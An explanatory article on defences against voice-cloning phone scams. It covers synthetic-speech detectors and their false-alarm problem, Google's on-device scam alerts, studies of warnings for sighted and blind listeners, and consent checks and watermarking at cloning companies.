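A synthetic speech detector is a program trained on many recordings of voices labelled as real or artificial. The Fraunhofer detector, which Müller and Choong ran alongside their listening game, has two parts. The first, Wav2Vec 2.0, is a general speech model that turns the sound into a long series of numbers describing its features. The second, AASIST, detects patterns across time and pitch that distinguish real recordings from artificial ones, and produces a score.

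Synthetic speech contains such patterns because cloning programs don't reproduce everything about a person's voice. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, models trained to keep their average error low drift towards an average voice and lose some of the ways a particular person's throat and mouth shape each sound. They may also pronounce common words consistently but shift accent on rare ones.

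The Fraunhofer detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the human players. The detector's accuracy exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of speech system, but fell to 84.7% on systems that start with noise and gradually refine it, and to 83.7% on systems that generate speech piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Piece-by-piece systems dominate freely available voice software, so the detector did relatively badly on a kind of system that a criminal could easily obtain.

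Detectors weaken on new systems because they learn the traces of the systems they trained on. A new cloning program may leave different traces, and the detector has no general idea of a human voice to fall back on. Müller and Choong give no separate accuracy for systems that were missing from the training data, so 94.5% may be too high for a program released next month. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.)

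Fakes are harder to detect over the phone because the line cuts off high frequencies and compresses the sound. A detector trained on clean recordings could mistake the resulting distortions for signs of a fake. The players and the detector judged audio files on a website, not phone calls. How far accuracy would fall on a particular network depends on its compression and on whether the developers trained the detector on similar calls.

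Even 94.5% accuracy would be far too low for a detector that screened every call. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that the detector misclassifies 5.5% of real voices and 5.5% of clones. The equal error rates are an assumption, because the published figure combines the two. In a million calls, the detector would catch about 95 of the 100 clones but also flag about 55,000 genuine calls, so only about one alert in 580 would be correct. A household that received five calls a day would get a false alarm every three or four days, and would probably soon ignore the alerts.

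For half of its alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 10,600. False alarms are therefore the main obstacle, and detectors may be no better than people at avoiding them. In a comparison by Warren and colleagues, described in the survey, people recognised genuine voices as human more often than several standard detectors did.

The detector becomes much more useful if it runs only when there is another reason for suspicion. If it checked only calls in which someone urgently asks for money, and one in ten of those used a cloned voice, about two in three alerts would be right. The lack of an alert would still be weak evidence that the call is genuine, because a human accomplice who sobs convincingly produces no synthetic sound to detect.

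A synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud. Some people who can't speak use artificial voices, and businesses use them to answer customers. An alert that a voice is synthetic is most informative when the caller claims to be a relative who normally uses their own voice.

### Alerts based on the conversation

The Scam Detection feature on Google's phones uses an on-device AI model to check what the caller says for signs of fraud during the call. If the caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. This method should work equally well against a cloned voice and a human impostor, because both have to ask for the money.

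Few people have the feature so far. Google's *Use Scam Detection* lists the Pixel 6 and later models in the United States, and the Pixel 9 and later in 12 other countries, including Britain, Germany, India and Japan, though some cheaper models have it only in the United States. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced that the company was extending it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States, which Android Authority (2026) reported in February. Pixel owners have to switch it on.

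Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that the phone never analyses calls with saved contacts, which is the most important limit for families. This protects private conversations and avoids many false alarms. But if a fraudster spoofs a daughter's number and the phone matches it to her saved contact, scam detection will presumably stay off during the most convincing version of the fraud. It should be more useful when the fraudster poses as the daughter from an unfamiliar number and claims her phone is broken.

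Google also by default checks text messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. The feature covers messages in Google's own app, but most "Hi Mum" messages arrive through WhatsApp.

There is little evidence on how well the call alerts work. Google cites a survey of people who had tried an early version, but they had chosen to use it and may have been unusually alert to scams. It also cites an evaluation it paid Leviathan Security Group to do, which gave the Pixel 9 Pro the highest score of four phones for protection against fraud. That evaluation covered only features that are on by default, so it seems to have left out the call alerts. Neither source gives the share of fake distress calls that the phone would catch, or how often it would interrupt a genuine call from a relative in trouble.

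A Korean experiment gives a better idea of the possible error rates. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 571 recorded fraud cases in which callers posed as prosecutors. They trained small language models to recognise the scam script and predict the caller's next line. The best model classified 98% of the test excerpts correctly. It wrongly flagged about 1% of all excerpts, or about 2% of the honest ones, which made up half the test. By the same calculation, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training, wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest excerpts.

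If one call in 100 from unknown numbers were a scam, about one in three of the best model's alerts would be correct, given its error rates. That is far better than one in 580, but much of the difference comes from assuming that fraud is more common among the calls it checks. The honest excerpts all involved a real police officer issuing a summons, which sounds much like the fraud, so the model might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary calls. It might also miss many distress calls, because it was trained on scammers posing as prosecutors rather than grandchildren.

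### What an alert does to the listener

An accurate alert protects people only if they act on it, so Kim's team also tested how alerts affect suspicion. They played 98 people a simulated prosecutor scam in five stages. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw predictions of what the caller would say next at every stage. The table gives each group's average suspicion, where higher numbers mean more suspicion.

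| Stage of the call | No alert | One warning | Alerts at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller alleges the listener's involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Differences among the groups were statistically significant only in the last two stages. The researchers conclude that alerts at every stage work better than a single warning, because overall the single warning did not differ significantly from no alert. But the single warning came at the fourth stage and can't have affected the first three, so the overall comparison understates its effect. By the final stage, people who had received the single warning were 1.2 points more suspicious than those with no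 alert, and only 0.1 points less suspicious than those with alerts throughout. One warning when the caller asks for something may therefore provide most of the benefit of repeated alerts, and it would annoy people less.

Even this result is tentative. The researchers tested each of the five stages separately, and neither significant difference would remain significant after a strict correction for running five tests. They had also told participants that the caller might be a scammer, which raised everyone's suspicion from the start. Someone who suspects a scam may still pay. The grandmother in the earlier example, who could not check the story, would pay even if she thought there was a 75% chance of fraud.

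A visual warning is easy to miss when the phone is against the ear, and useless to many blind people. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024) tested spoken warnings in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*. They phoned 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans, who had signed up for an interview but did not expect the call. A recorded message offered a lower interest rate or threatened legal action over a Social Security number, and asked them to press 1. For two-thirds of the participants, the message began with a spoken warning, either a short one or one that included a reason, such as that banks never demand quick account changes by phone.

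Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, the software that reads a display aloud, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. None of the 24 people assigned to the call without a warning pressed 1, so the warnings could not have reduced the number who did, although the researchers conclude that the warnings work. Many participants also let the call go to voicemail, including all six sighted people assigned to the interest-rate call without a warning.

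In interviews, participants liked warnings that gave a reason. In a pilot, four people preferred a warning that didn't ask them to press any keys, because being asked to do so could sound like part of the scam. When a network marked a call "Scam Likely", some blind participants' screen readers did not read out the number, so they couldn't recognise a genuine caller the network had mislabelled.

Sharevski's team also describe earlier research in which blind people were confused when a number they recognised carried a scam warning. A mother whose phone showed both her daughter's name and "Scam Likely" would face the same contradiction. A better message might be "This may not be your daughter's phone. Hang up and call her." She could then check whether the call was real, and following the advice would do no harm if the label was wrong.

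### Safeguards at cloning companies

Voice-cloning companies can act before a call takes place, and their strongest safeguard is proof of consent. A company could require the speaker to read out a sentence chosen at that moment and compare the recording with the sample, which would stop a stranger from cloning a grandson's voice just by uploading a video of him. According to eWeek, the four companies that relied on a tick-box in Consumer Reports' 2025 assessment were ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, and only Descript and Resemble AI had meaningful safeguards.

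Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommended a technical check of the speaker's consent and stronger enforcement of existing consumer protection laws. Any of the four companies may have tightened its rules since, so the assessment is better evidence of how easily fraudsters could get voice clones then than of how easily they can now.

A company can also block certain uses, such as a script in which a crying relative begs for bail. It is hard to block only the scams, because a radio play or a fraud-prevention course might need the same words. Researchers such as Heiding and colleagues need them too, and Sharevski's team started with ElevenLabs' stock voices when developing its spoken warnings.

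Watermarks and tracing help mainly after an AI company has produced the speech. A watermark is a signal in the sound, ideally inaudible, that matching software can find. Because the software looks for a known mark, it could give a phone much stronger evidence than an ordinary detector, provided the phone has the software and the mark survives the telephone line. A missing watermark doesn't show whether a voice is human or AI-generated, since human speech and unmarked AI speech both lack one.

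Tracing means that an AI company keeps records of which customer generated a piece of speech. Police could use these records to find a fraudster if the customer gave a real identity and someone recorded the call. Victims seldom have a recording, and without one it is hard even to establish that the voice was a clone, as in Sharon Brightwell's case.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. This duty covers only labelling, so a marked clone of a man's voice, made without his consent, could still deceive his grandmother if her phone doesn't check for the mark.

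Freely downloadable models limit all these safeguards, because no company can ask for consent, refuse a script or keep a record when someone runs a cloning program on their own computer. Müller and Choong's players caught only 65.9% of the fakes from the model family that dominates this free software, so these voices are not obviously less convincing than commercial ones. Consent checks would still be worthwhile if they stopped people who lack the skill to set up such a program. They would do less against an organised call centre, which can pay somebody to set it up or keep using human actors.

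### Privacy and access

The checks differ greatly in how much they intrude. Caller ID authentication uses the number and the telephone company's knowledge of its customer, so nobody has to listen to the call. A conversation alert has to process everything both people say. Google's phones do this without storing the audio or sending it elsewhere, and they beep at the start of the call and every few minutes to notify both people. Participants in Sharevski's interviews worried most about a lack of control and transparency. A network that analysed everyone's calls on its own computers would give them more reason to worry, though it could protect people with any phone.

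That is an advantage because the people distress callers target are often the least likely to own the latest phone. Alerts on a Pixel or a new Galaxy don't help someone who answers a landline. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 39% of landline users had received a suspicious call on their landline in the past three months, compared with 32% of mobile users on their mobile. A grandson can buy his grandmother a new phone and switch the alerts on, but she has to be willing to use it, and he has to know that the alerts don't cover calls from saved contacts.
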